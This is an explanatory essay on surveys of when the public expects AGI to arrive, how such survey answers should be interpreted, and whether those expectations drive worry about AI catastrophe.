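# Public beliefs about when AGI will arrive and how they relate to worry about AI

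## The question, and the argument that links AGI's date to worry

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people can. Pollsters have asked members of the public when they expect AGI to exist and, usually in separate questions, how much AI worries them. One argument linking the two is that people worry more than they used to because AGI seems close and they fear what it might do. This may be true, but the argument makes several claims, and any of them could be false even if the others are true. A poll that finds many worried people who also expect AGI soon does not show whether the expectation caused the worry.

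### AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence

Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in a 1997 paper to describe systems that would rival or surpass the human brain and could do nearly any work that otherwise needs human intelligence. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, describes eight definitions in current use. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes systems able to do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, requires the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult and scores AI models on ten abilities, such as reasoning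 and memory. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

Survey researchers often avoid the term "AGI" and ask about human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people at most or all tasks or jobs. The Swedish survey in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), for instance, asked about computers or robots that could perform all types of jobs as well as humans. A related phrase, "high-level machine intelligence", has had at least two meanings: machines that do most professions as well as a typical person, and machines that outperform people at every task. Small differences in definition can change the answers a lot. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but did not give the full automation of labour the same chance until 2116.

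Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. It differs from AGI in level of ability, while the "general" in AGI refers to breadth. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. The survey behind *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) is therefore useful because it asked US adults for separate guesses about AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence.

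By some definitions, AGI has already arrived. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. Neither gave a definition or a test, and the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that no generally accepted test exists. Other researchers disagree that AGI has arrived. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI research, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the entire internet to learn. Members of the public who agree with Huang have no future date to report, so the question of whether a nearer AGI is more worrying does not apply to them in the same way.

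### Why the expected date matters

AI catastrophe here means harm on the scale of human extinction, permanent loss of human control or mass death. The usual worry about AGI is that a system that can do human intellectual work can also build better AI. This could speed up progress and lead to superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment, the problem of making such systems reliably do what people want.

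On this view, the date AGI arrives determines how long people have to prepare. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a trade-off in which a later arrival leaves more time for alignment work but exposes humanity to its other dangers for longer. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) says that different strategies make sense for an early and a late AGI, and notes the common claim that an AI takeover is more likely if AGI comes soon. Sarma and colleagues describe policy exercises held in 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

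A distant AGI date can be a reason not to worry. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, measured how much respondents agreed with the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Anyone who accepts that reasoning should start to worry as the date approaches. The corresponding argument about the public is that believing AGI is near gives people a reason to worry.

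### The argument

Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. People hold real beliefs about when AGI will arrive.
2. Since 2022 the dates they expect have moved closer.
3. A nearer harm weighs more with people than the same harm further off.
4. People connect the arrival of AGI with catastrophe.
5. So catastrophe now feels nearer, and worry about AI has risen for that reason.

The year 2022 is there because OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT that November. It reached 100 million users within two months. Most people had known advanced AI from films and news reports, and now they could type a question and judge the reply for themselves. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of opinion research, describes a public that is knowingly using AI tools on a large scale for the first time. If ordinary people's sense of how far off AGI is has changed,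 ChatGPT is the likely explanation.

The release is still an imprecise dividing line, because within months prominent scientists and company leaders began warning publicly about extinction, and news coverage of AI of every kind grew. If a person's answers changed between a 2021 survey and a 2023 survey, the cause could be a new view of AGI's date, the warnings, or a bad experience with a chatbot.

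### Two readings of "nearer"

The claim that a nearer catastrophe is more worrying can mean two things, and they lead to different predictions.

On the rational reading, an earlier date changes the size of the risk. Consider only the harm a person might live to see, and suppose that any catastrophe would follow soon after AGI. Then, roughly,

chance of catastrophe in one's lifetime = chance that AGI arrives in one's lifetime × chance of catastrophe if it does.

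Suppose, using invented figures, that a woman expects to live another forty years and thinks AGI would have a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI arrives in those forty years, her lifetime risk is 1.5%. If ChatGPT leads her to raise the chance of arrival to 80%, the risk becomes 4%. She may also conclude that an earlier AGI leaves less time for alignment work and raise the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 10%, which makes the risk 8%. She would then be more worried because she sees a larger danger, not because of any special feeling about time.

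The same arithmetic implies that a new date should matter a lot to some people and very little to others. A 25-year-old who moves her expected date from 2050 to 2030 was already likely to live to see AGI, so only the loss of preparation time gives her a reason to worry more. For a 75-year-old, the same change turns an event after his death into one he will probably see. If people worried about their own lives in this way, worry should have risen more among the old than among the young, other things equal. Concern for grandchildren or for humanity as a whole would blur the pattern, because people would then worry about a catastrophe in 2050 whether or not they expected to be alive.

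On the psychological reading, an earlier date for AGI can make people worry more even if they don't think catastrophe has become more likely. An earlier date reduces psychological distance, which is how far away an event feels in time, space, social closeness or likelihood. A harm five years off may be easier to picture than one thirty years off. It may also matter more to people because of temporal discounting, the tendency to give an outcome less weight the later it comes.

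How close a danger feels does not have to depend on when people expect it, however. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that an AI takeover stays abstract for most people because nothing in their experience resembles it. They add that people underestimate exponential growth, so they easily dismiss scenarios of very fast AI progress as unrealistic. If they are right, someone could sincerely answer "2030" in a survey and feel no closer to danger than before. A news story about a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot can also make harm from AI feel close without changing anyone's view of when AGI will come. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues are campaigners looking for messages that mobilise people. They draw their explanations from general psychology and did not test whether varying the date of AGI changes how close the danger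 feels.

Telling the readings apart takes at least two questions, one about how probable a catastrophe is and one about how much it worries the respondent. If both answers rise as the respondent expects AGI sooner, the rational reading can explain the change. It cannot explain a rise in worry with no change in the estimated probability, at least when the probability question covered the respondent's own lifetime.

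### Surveys, correlation and cause

Almost all the evidence on these matters comes from surveys. A representative survey questions a small group chosen so that its answers approximate those of a whole population, such as all US adults. The most dependable method is probability sampling, which gives every member of the population a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, recruits its standing panel by random selection for this reason. A cheaper method is to recruit volunteers online and use quotas or weights to match the sample to the population in age, sex and similar traits. This can fail to correct for whatever made people volunteer, and people who already use AI may well be more likely to join an online panel. Of 112 studies of AI opinion that Dreksler and colleagues could classify, 18% used probability samples, 39% used quotas or adjustments,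 and 43% recruited online with neither.

Even a perfect sample can only show that two answers are correlated. Suppose people who expect AGI by 2030 are more worried than people who expect it in 2060. The early date may have caused the worry. But the worry may also have led to the early date (reverse causality), since an anxious person reads more alarming articles, which tend to contain short forecasts. Or a third factor may influence both answers (confounding). Knowledge of AI is a likely one. Dreksler and colleagues report that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it in general yet more concerned about certain risks, and the same knowledge could easily shift the date they expect. Researchers can account for such a factor by comparing people who are alike in that respect, but only if the survey measured it.

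Random assignment deals with both problems, as the textbook chapter *Association Is Not Causation* explains. If a coin toss decides who reads that AGI is five years away and who reads that it is fifty, the two groups should otherwise be alike on average, and any gap in worry afterwards comes from the message. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang used this design in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), giving 2,440 US adults messages with different AI timelines, though they asked about workplace automation, not catastrophe. But such experiments show only what one message does within a few minutes, while the argument concerns a change in public mood over several years.

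### What would support or undermine each premise

Survey respondents can give a date for AGI without ever having thought about it. If people hold real beliefs about when AGI will arrive, they should give similar answers a month later, or when the question is worded slightly differently. Their answers should also be consistent with each other, so nobody should expect superintelligence before human-level AI. If the dates change with the answer options or the order of the questions, that would suggest respondents are making them up on the spot.

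To show that the dates have moved closer, a researcher needs answers to the same question from comparable samples before and after November 2022. "Closer" could mean an earlier date or a shorter wait. Someone who said in both 2021 and 2026 that AGI would come in 2040 has kept the same date, but the wait has shrunk from nineteen years to fourteen. Someone who answered "in ten years" both times has moved the date from 2031 to 2036. Dreksler and colleagues found very few studies that repeat their AI questions on representative samples. The fullest was a monthly survey of a thousand Germans that ran from 2020 to 2024. Experts' forecasts are better documented. The median date for high-level machine intelligence fell from 2060 to 2047 between surveys of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, but ordinary people may never have heard of those forecasts.

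The argument assumes that people in general give more weight to a harm when it is nearer. Psychologists and economists can test this premise without mentioning AI, by keeping the harm and its probability fixed and changing only the delay. If people treated near and distant harms alike, or preferred to get a bad event over with, that would count against the premise. Money and minor pains are easy to study, but findings about them might not apply to human extinction.

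Whether people link AGI to catastrophe depends on what comes to mind when they hear of it. Evidence for the link would be respondents who mention catastrophe unprompted, or who rate it as more probable if AGI arrives. The link is weak if they think first of medical advances or lost jobs. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), named job loss as his main concern and pictured self-driving trucks running around the clock. Expecting AGI sooner could worry him a good deal without making him think of extinction. The link can also fail because people may fear disaster from AI that falls well short of AGI. Sarma and colleagues likewise argue that AI may gain dangerous abilities in cyberattacks or biology before it reaches AGI under any definition.

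The four premises do not establish the conclusion, because all four could be true while worry stayed flat or rose for some other reason. For example, Ortutay and Sanders mention company leaders who call for a slowdown and political fights over data centres, either of which could alarm someone who has no view about AGI. Supporting the conclusion would require data showing that worry about catastrophe in particular has risen, mainly among people whose expected dates moved, and experiments in which an earlier date raises worry. Few existing questions are suitable for this. In the studies that Dreksler and colleagues analysed, 88% of questions were about what people know or think about AI and 4% were about how they feel. If expected dates have not moved since 2022, they cannot explain a rise in worry since then, although they might still explain why some people worry more than others in the same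 year.

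## What it means to have a belief about when AGI will arrive

Pollsters have several ways of asking people when they expect AGI. The same public can seem to expect it in fifteen years when asked one way, and not to expect it at all when asked another.

### Dates, probabilities and yes-or-no questions

The simplest method is to ask for a single date or number of years. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* collected such guesses in a US survey. A single date is easy to report, but it doesn't show how sure the respondent is. Two people may both write "2040" when one is nearly certain and the other thinks any year this century is about as likely.

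Probability questions let people express that doubt. Respondents say how likely AGI is to exist by a given year, or by which year its probability will reach a given level. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, tried both versions on 825 US adults in May 2024. They asked about AI that can perceive and feel, not AGI, but the lesson about formats applies to both. Respondents who were given years gave median probabilities of 5% for the present, 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100. Those who were given probabilities gave median years of 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The median answers therefore imply a 60% chance by 2100 in one version, but a 90% chance by 2075 in the other.

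Respondents who filled in years could not choose "never", and the researchers warn that this may have made their dates too early. In a separate question, the public gave a median chance of 25% that AI would never have subjective experience. Anyone who believes that cannot consistently name a year by which AI is 90% likely to have it, because the probability can never rise above 75%. The two versions agreed better in the middle of the range. When the researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, the dates at which the curves reached 50% did not differ significantly between the versions.

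A third method is to ask people first whether AGI will ever exist, and then when. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a version of this with probabilities. The institute asked its standing panel, which includes AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, if it happens, a median year of 2050.

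A person who held these median views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80%), which is less than even odds. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in about 2057.

The methods also differ in what they do with people who have no future date to give.

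| Question | AGI is already here | AGI will never exist | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single date | No future year fits, so the question needs a separate option | No year fits, so the question needs a separate option | The respondent guesses or skips, unless there is an option |
| Probability by a year | 100% for the present year | 0% for every year | The respondent must still choose a number, perhaps 50% |
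| Yes or no, then a date | "Yes" and the earliest date on offer, which is still wrong | "No", with no date to follow | The respondent picks a side or skips, unless there is an option |

### The Swedish survey

The sociologists Filip Fors Connolly, Mikael Hjerm and Sara Kalucza used the yes-or-no method in *When Will AI Transform Society?* They invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults between June and October 2024, first online and then, after several reminders, with a paper form. Of those invited, 1,026 (25.4%) completed the survey. Random invitation avoids the problems of volunteer panels, but people with no interest in AI may have been the most likely to ignore the invitation.

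Respondents said whether AI development would lead to each of six outcomes. For each outcome they expected, they then chose one of six periods for when it would happen, from less than one year to more than twenty. The outcome closest to AGI was computers or robots able to "perform all types of jobs as well as humans". The last two columns below are calculated from the published percentages for each period.

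| Outcome | Expect it at all | Expect it within 10 years | Median wait among those who expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 82.6% | 57.3% | 6–10 years |
| Major rise in unemployment | 40.9% | 27.8% | 6–10 years |
| Major improvement in living standards | 40.3% | 20.2% | about 10 years |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 38.7% | 27.8% | 6–10 years |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 33.9% | 9.5% | about 15 years |
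| AI doing all jobs as well as humans | 28.4% | 13.1% | 11–15 years |

In this survey, 71.6% of Swedish respondents said AGI will never arrive, so the median respondent does not expect it. Among those who do expect it, the median answer is 11 to 15 years, or roughly between 2035 and 2039. This second figure is a conditional median, because it leaves out everyone who answered "never". Both figures are accurate, but a headline saying that "Swedes expect AGI" in the late 2030s would describe fewer than three in ten respondents. The article's abstract places AGI "beyond 20 years", an option chosen by only about one in five of those who expect it.

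A conditional median can also move in a misleading direction. Suppose that 20 in every 100 Swedes switched from believing AGI will never arrive to expecting it in more than twenty years. More Swedes would expect AGI than before, and none would expect it later than they used to. Yet the conditional median would rise from 11–15 years to more than twenty, because it previously excluded these people and would now include their late estimates. Comparing conditional medians from different years therefore requires knowing how many people said "never" each time.

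The questionnaire had no "don't know" option. The results for the AGI question cover 938 people, so 88 of those who completed the survey presumably skipped it, and others with no view may have chosen "will not". Experiments on other subjects suggest that about 20 to 25% of respondents would have chosen "don't know" if it had been offered. Even if all of them had come from the "will not" group, more than 60% of the people who still gave an opinion would have said that AGI will never arrive. The finding that most Swedes with an opinion did not expect AGI is therefore fairly reliable, though the exact figure of 71.6% is less so.

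Fors Connolly and colleagues thought that knowledge of AI would matter more for when people expect a change than for whether they expect it. They asked respondents to rate their own knowledge on a four-point scale. Among those who expected AGI, this rating had almost no correlation with the date they gave (0.02). For superintelligence the correlation was 0.14, with people who claimed more knowledge expecting a slightly longer wait. That accounts for about 2% of the variation in their answers. These results give no sign that Swedes who feel informed about AI have converged on an earlier date. The dates could still be more than guesses, because well-informed people also disagree about AGI and a self-rating is a poor test of knowledge.

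### Why more people expected superintelligence than human-level AI

Among the Swedes, 33.9% expected uncontrollable superintelligence, but only 28.4% expected AI that can do every job as well as a human. At least 5.5% must therefore expect the first without the second. That looks like a contradiction, since a superintelligence should be able to do whatever a human can.

The wording may partly explain this. The question about jobs mentioned robots and covered all types of work, including nursing, plumbing and cutting hair. A person can believe that a machine will outsmart every government and still doubt that it will ever do these jobs as well as a human. Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that asking about jobs instead of tasks made their respondents more sceptical, as it seems to have done with the AI researchers surveyed in 2023.

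The two questions also differ in tone, since one describes a technical achievement and the other describes machines that "become impossible for humans to control". People who are uneasy about AI may agree with the second because it expresses their unease. The Swedish data give this idea some support. The researchers used latent class analysis, which sorts respondents by their patterns of answers, and found three groups. They omitted the jobs question from this analysis because they considered it neither good nor bad news.

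The optimists, 47% of the sample, nearly all expected medical breakthroughs, and 60% of them expected better living standards. Only 11% expected uncontrollable superintelligence. The ambivalent group, 42% of the sample, also mostly expected medical breakthroughs, but about 70% of them expected mass unemployment, 69% expected damage to democracy and 65% expected uncontrollable superintelligence. The sceptics, the remaining 11%, expected little of any kind, and none of them thought living standards would improve. The ambivalent group therefore contains about four in five of all those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, so many Swedes who expected it also had a generally dark view of AI. A question about uncontrollable machines may thus already partly measure worry, which matters for any later comparison of timelines with worry.

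The remaining possibility is that people made up their answers on the spot. They could choose only "will" or "will not", so someone who had never thought about either question could easily give two inconsistent answers. But the dates people gave are evidence against pure guesswork. More Swedes expected human-level AI than superintelligence within ten years (13.1% against 9.5%) and within fifteen (19.8% against 17.1%), as one would expect. More people expected superintelligence overall only because more placed it over fifteen years away. Among respondents who gave dates for both, the two dates correlated at 0.70, the highest for any pair of outcomes in the survey. Some of that correlation could be habit, since a person who ticks "11–15 years" once may tick it again, and the dates for all six outcomes were correlated to some degree.

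### Answers built during the interview

Survey researchers call an answer with no real opinion behind it a nonattitude. The idea comes from Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Converse studied a panel of Americans who answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The correlation between answers given two years apart was only about 0.3 to 0.5.

*Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews Converse's reasoning. If people had really been changing their minds, the overall totals should have shifted, and answers four years apart should have differed more than answers two years apart. Neither happened, so Converse proposed that the public consisted of people with fixed opinions and people who answered at random. Under this "black-and-white" model, everyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was guessing, so their 1958 answers should have had no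 relation to their 1960 answers. The model fitted almost perfectly on one question, about electric power and housing, and came close on the others. In the most extreme case, it implied that as many as 80% of people had no real position.

Other political scientists rejected this conclusion. Christopher Achen blamed the questions, which he thought so vague that people with stable views could not tell which answer matched them. John Pierce and Douglas Rose, in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974), argued that a real attitude can produce somewhat different answers on different days. Smith thought that both sides distinguished too sharply between having an attitude and lacking one. Some people do not know what a question refers to. Others understand it but have never considered it, and it is unclear whether their honest first reaction should count as an attitude.

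There is good evidence that some survey respondents give opinions on questions about which they have none. Smith describes experiments by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser in which the share of people choosing "don't know" typically rose by 20 to 25 percentage points when the interviewer explicitly offered it. In a 1978 survey that asked Americans how liberal or conservative they were, 4.7% chose "don't know" when it was not offered and 22.4% did when it was. In an older study of adults in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, between 14% and 47% of the people who could not define a term in a question still gave an opinion on the question. "Artificial general intelligence" is the sort of term that many respondents could not define.

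Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, explained unstable answers differently. They noted that when researchers repeat a typical political question after a few months, only about half the public gives the same answer. In their view, most people have a collection of partly conflicting thoughts about an issue, rather than a fixed opinion or no opinion, and they answer from whichever thoughts the question brings up. To study this, they interviewed 457 Americans by telephone in May 1987 and 360 of them again in June. They asked what came to mind on three issues, including whether the government should guarantee everyone a standard of living.

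Almost everyone, including the least informed, had something relevant to say. Around 40% of people raised points on both sides of an issue in a single interview, and about two thirds did over the two interviews. Zaller and Feldman tentatively concluded that a single dominant thought usually determines the answer, and that a different thought may dominate a month later, in which case the person is in effect answering a different question.

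Answers about AGI could vary in the same way. A woman who has just watched a chatbot explain her tax form may write "five years". A month later, after the chatbot has told her about a train that does not exist, she may write "never". If the word "robots" makes her think of her robot vacuum, she may say "never" both times. These answers are not random, and she may mean each of them, but none is a settled view about when AGI will arrive.

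The comparison with political opinions is limited because the arrival of AGI is a matter of fact, whereas whether the government should guarantee incomes is a matter of values. Smith reports that people admit ignorance much more readily on factual questions, so a good "don't know" option might remove many of the guesses. But Converse and his colleagues associated stable answers with, among other things, closeness to everyday life and importance to the respondent, and the date of AGI probably had little of either for most people before 2022. People may also hold opinions that they can't put into words for a pollster, and Zaller later conceded that his work had underrated these. For example, someone may be quite sure that AI is advancing quickly but be unable to name a year for AGI.

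### Percentages and "1 in X"

Answers about human extinction depend especially strongly on the form of the question. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the risk of various catastrophes. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, as Williams and the institute describe in a later post. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports the results.

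When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance", after showing them the chances of a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Their median estimates were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the percentage estimates.

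The second survey changed both the format and the examples, so it cannot show which mattered more. A person who has just read about lightning and presidents may pick a number of similar size. Percentages may have pushed answers up, because a very small chance needs a string of decimals and someone who means "hardly any" may simply put 1% or 2%. "1 in 20 people" also tends to sound riskier than "5%", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). People who want to express the same level of alarm might therefore choose smaller chances in the "1 in X" format, though this could hardly explain a gap of this size by itself. Showing one group the examples with percentages and another group "1 in X" without examples would separate the causes.

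Answers are similarly unstable in other surveys. Spencer Greenberg ran several online studies in 2017 in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction within fifty years ranged from 0.00001% to 1%, according to the forum post *public opinion about existential risk*. The average estimates were between 11% and 18% because a minority in each study put the chance at 50% or more.

Estimates of when AGI will arrive are probably less sensitive to the answer format, because most of the probabilities people give for AI milestones are well away from zero, where percentages and "1 in X" answers are easier to compare. But the rational version of the argument about worry multiplies the chance that AGI arrives by the chance that it ends in catastrophe. If the second number can be 2% or 1 in 30 million depending on the format, the product is a very poor measure of how large people think the danger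 is. Comparisons between people who answered the same question in the same format are more reliable.

### When an answer counts as a belief

A belief about when AGI will arrive can be imprecise. Someone who consistently expects AGI within her lifetime but could not choose between 2035 and 2050 has a belief that could affect how much she worries. "Never" and "it is already here" can also be beliefs. An answer expresses a belief if it reflects something the person thought before the interviewer asked and will still think afterwards.

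To have a belief about when AGI will arrive, respondents have to know what AGI means. The question should describe it in ordinary words, say whether it includes physical work, and allow people to answer "never", "already here" and "don't know". If the same people answer again some weeks later, those who expected AGI relatively early the first time should mostly do so again, even if their exact answers change. The correlation between the two sets of answers should be well above the 0.3 to 0.5 that Converse found.

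A person's answers should also be consistent with one another, both in the order of the dates and across question formats. A respondent who names 2040 as the year by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived should give a probability near 50% when asked about 2040. The probabilities she gives for AGI arriving by 2100 and for it never arriving should not add up to more than 100%.

Finally, the belief should affect what else she thinks. We might expect a mother who thinks AI will do all jobs within ten years to have doubts about her teenager's plan to train as an accountant. If she has none, her answer may be sincere but play no part in her thinking, and it would be surprising if it affected her worry about catastrophe.

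The Swedish survey meets some of these conditions. Its questions used plain words and allowed "never" as an answer, and the expected dates mostly came in a sensible order. No respondent was interviewed twice or asked for the same forecast in two formats, so the stability of the answers is unknown. Fors Connolly and colleagues themselves call for research on how reliable such guesses are. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues similarly warn that their American respondents had probably thought little about the subject beforehand. Those respondents' median confidence in their own forecasts was 52 out of 100.

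Unreliable dates would distort any comparison with worry. Random guesses make a real connection look weaker than it is. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the date × reliability of the worry answer),

where reliability is roughly the correlation between answers to the same question on two occasions. Suppose the true correlation between expecting AGI soon and worrying about it were 0.4, with a reliability of 0.4 for the dates and 0.7 for worry. A survey would then find a correlation of only about 0.21. Guesses that follow a person's mood do the opposite, because a frightened respondent with no view about AGI may simply write "soon".

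## When ordinary people expect human-level AI, and whether the date has moved

The second premise of the argument is that people now expect AGI sooner than they did before ChatGPT. No pollster seems to have published answers to the same question about AGI's date from both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The available surveys are mostly American and use different definitions and answer formats. The only forecast that researchers collected both before and after the release is about sentient AI, which is different from AGI. Still, the surveys show that years before ChatGPT existed, many Americans already expected human-level AI within about a decade.

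### Forecasts before ChatGPT

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. They defined it as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human can today, including answering the subtle common-sense questions that travel agents get. They told respondents to ignore work that law or custom reserves for humans, such as serving on a jury. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068, according to *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of the results published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Answers varied widely. For 2028, a quarter of respondents gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 70% or more.

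To compare the public with AI researchers, Zhang and Dafoe converted these probabilities into a single date. They fitted a curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's three answers to get a probability for every year, then averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2026, compared with 2061 in a 2016 survey of AI researchers.

The researchers had forecast something harder to achieve, machines that outperform all humans at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this could explain a gap of 35 years, partly because of a pilot survey they had run in July 2017 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. They asked respondents about "human-level AI", meaning computer systems that operate with the intelligence of an average human being. The median probabilities were 44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067, again much earlier than the researchers' forecasts.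 But this definition was also less demanding than the researchers' one, so the pilot does not show what the public would have said about machines that outperform all humans at all tasks.

The pilot is more useful for showing how much two surveys can differ when opinion has probably not changed. A straight line between its first two answers reaches 50% in about 2030, four years later than the date from the 2018 survey. On the ten-year question, the two surveys differ by ten percentage points. The new sample and the new definition are more likely explanations for these differences than Americans becoming more impressed by AI in the year between the surveys.

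GovAI also describes a survey in which the AI researcher Toby Walsh questioned AI experts and readers of a news article about AI. The median reader gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2039, and the median expert by 2061. The readers had chosen to read about AI and fill in a survey on it, so they are not typical of the public.

Technical training made only a small difference in the 2018 survey. The 195 respondents with a computer science or engineering degree gave a median 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. Their median for 2038 was 70%, the same as everyone else's, but for 2068 it was 73%, compared with 88% for other respondents.

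The early date from 2018 may be unreliable, because respondents who had no idea still had to give a probability, and many people say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they don't know. The median for the nearest year was 54%, close to what such people would answer. The rise to 70% and 88% for later years doesn't rule this out, because someone who starts at 50% out of ignorance would still go higher for longer periods. If many respondents did this, the public's expectation in 2018 was vaguer, and perhaps later, than "2026" suggests.

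### Dates given in 2023

The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI and other nonhuman minds, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey series. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), a supplement to the series, surveyed 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023, recruiting them from commercial online panels and weighting their answers to match the census. The respondents' median guesses were two years until someone creates the first AGI, five years until the first human-level AI and five years until the first superintelligence, according to the institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*.

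The researchers left all three terms undefined to learn how people understood them. This makes the two-year figure for AGI hard to interpret. AGI and human-level AI mean nearly the same thing to specialists, but the public expected AGI three years sooner. Someone unfamiliar with the phrase "artificial general intelligence" could reasonably take it to mean AI for general use, such as ChatGPT. "Human-level AI" is easier to understand, so the five-year answer is probably the better guide to what people expected.

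Two features of the survey may have made the dates earlier. The medians leave out everyone who answered that the event would never happen. Respondents also answered questions about the risks of AI and measures to make it safer before they reached the timeline questions. Having just considered whether AI will cause human extinction, they may have been readier to believe that powerful AI is close. Pauketat and colleagues did not ask a comparison group the timeline questions first, so the size of this effect is unknown.

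Public First, a British research company, had polled adults in the US and the UK a few months earlier, in March 2023. Its report, *What does the public think about AI?* (2023), has the same title as the later review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues. On average, the 2,052 adults in the US edition expected a human-level AGI to arrive between 2023 and 2029, while the 2,000 adults in the UK edition expected it between 2030 and 2039.

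Among the Americans, 28% said that human-level AGI already existed. Many of them probably meant it, because 29% of the same sample, when comparing today's most advanced AI with various animals, thought its intelligence was closest to an adult human's, while only 10% chose a dog. The British answered the animal question almost identically (27% and 10%), so the two publics seem to have had a similar opinion of existing AI, even though the British expected AGI later.

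Answers to a question about work were more cautious. Public First found that 45% of American workers believed an AI could do their job better than they could within the next decade, and the figure rose only moderately when it extended the period to the distant future. If the average American really expected AI to match humans by 2029, one might expect more than 45% of workers to think it would overtake them by 2033. The two answers can be consistent, since human-level AI need not be better than a given person at that person's job. People may also have had an impressive chatbot in mind when answering the AGI question and their actual working day when answering the one about work.

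### Sentient AI before and after ChatGPT

The main AIMS survey was run both before and after ChatGPT's release, but respondents were asked when AI will be sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences such as happiness and suffering. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, compared answers from 2021 with those of 1,169 US adults in April and May 2023. Among people who thought sentient AI would exist at some point or already did, the median expected wait fell from ten years to five, which moved the expected date from 2031 to 2028.

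The five-year drop in the median was not statistically significant, so chance differences between the two samples could have produced it. Because people tend to guess round numbers of years, the median can jump from 10 to 5 when only a few respondents answer differently. Nine of the 93 comparisons between the two years were significant, including a rise in how likely people thought it was that AI would become sentient within 100 years. This is better evidence that ChatGPT changed people's minds about whether sentient AI will ever exist than about when it will arrive.

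A small change to the questionnaire makes the drop even harder to trust. In 2021, respondents typed "0" if they thought sentient AI would never exist and "-1" if they thought it already did. The 2023 survey swapped these codes. Zero is the natural answer to "how many years from now?" for someone who thinks sentient AI already exists. Anyone who typed it for that reason in 2021 counted as a "never" and was left out of the median, which made the median wait longer. In 2023, anyone who typed "0" to mean "never" counted as expecting no wait, which made the median shorter. Either mistake would make people seem to expect sentient AI sooner in 2023 than in 2021, even if nobody had changed their mind. It is unclear how many people made these mistakes.

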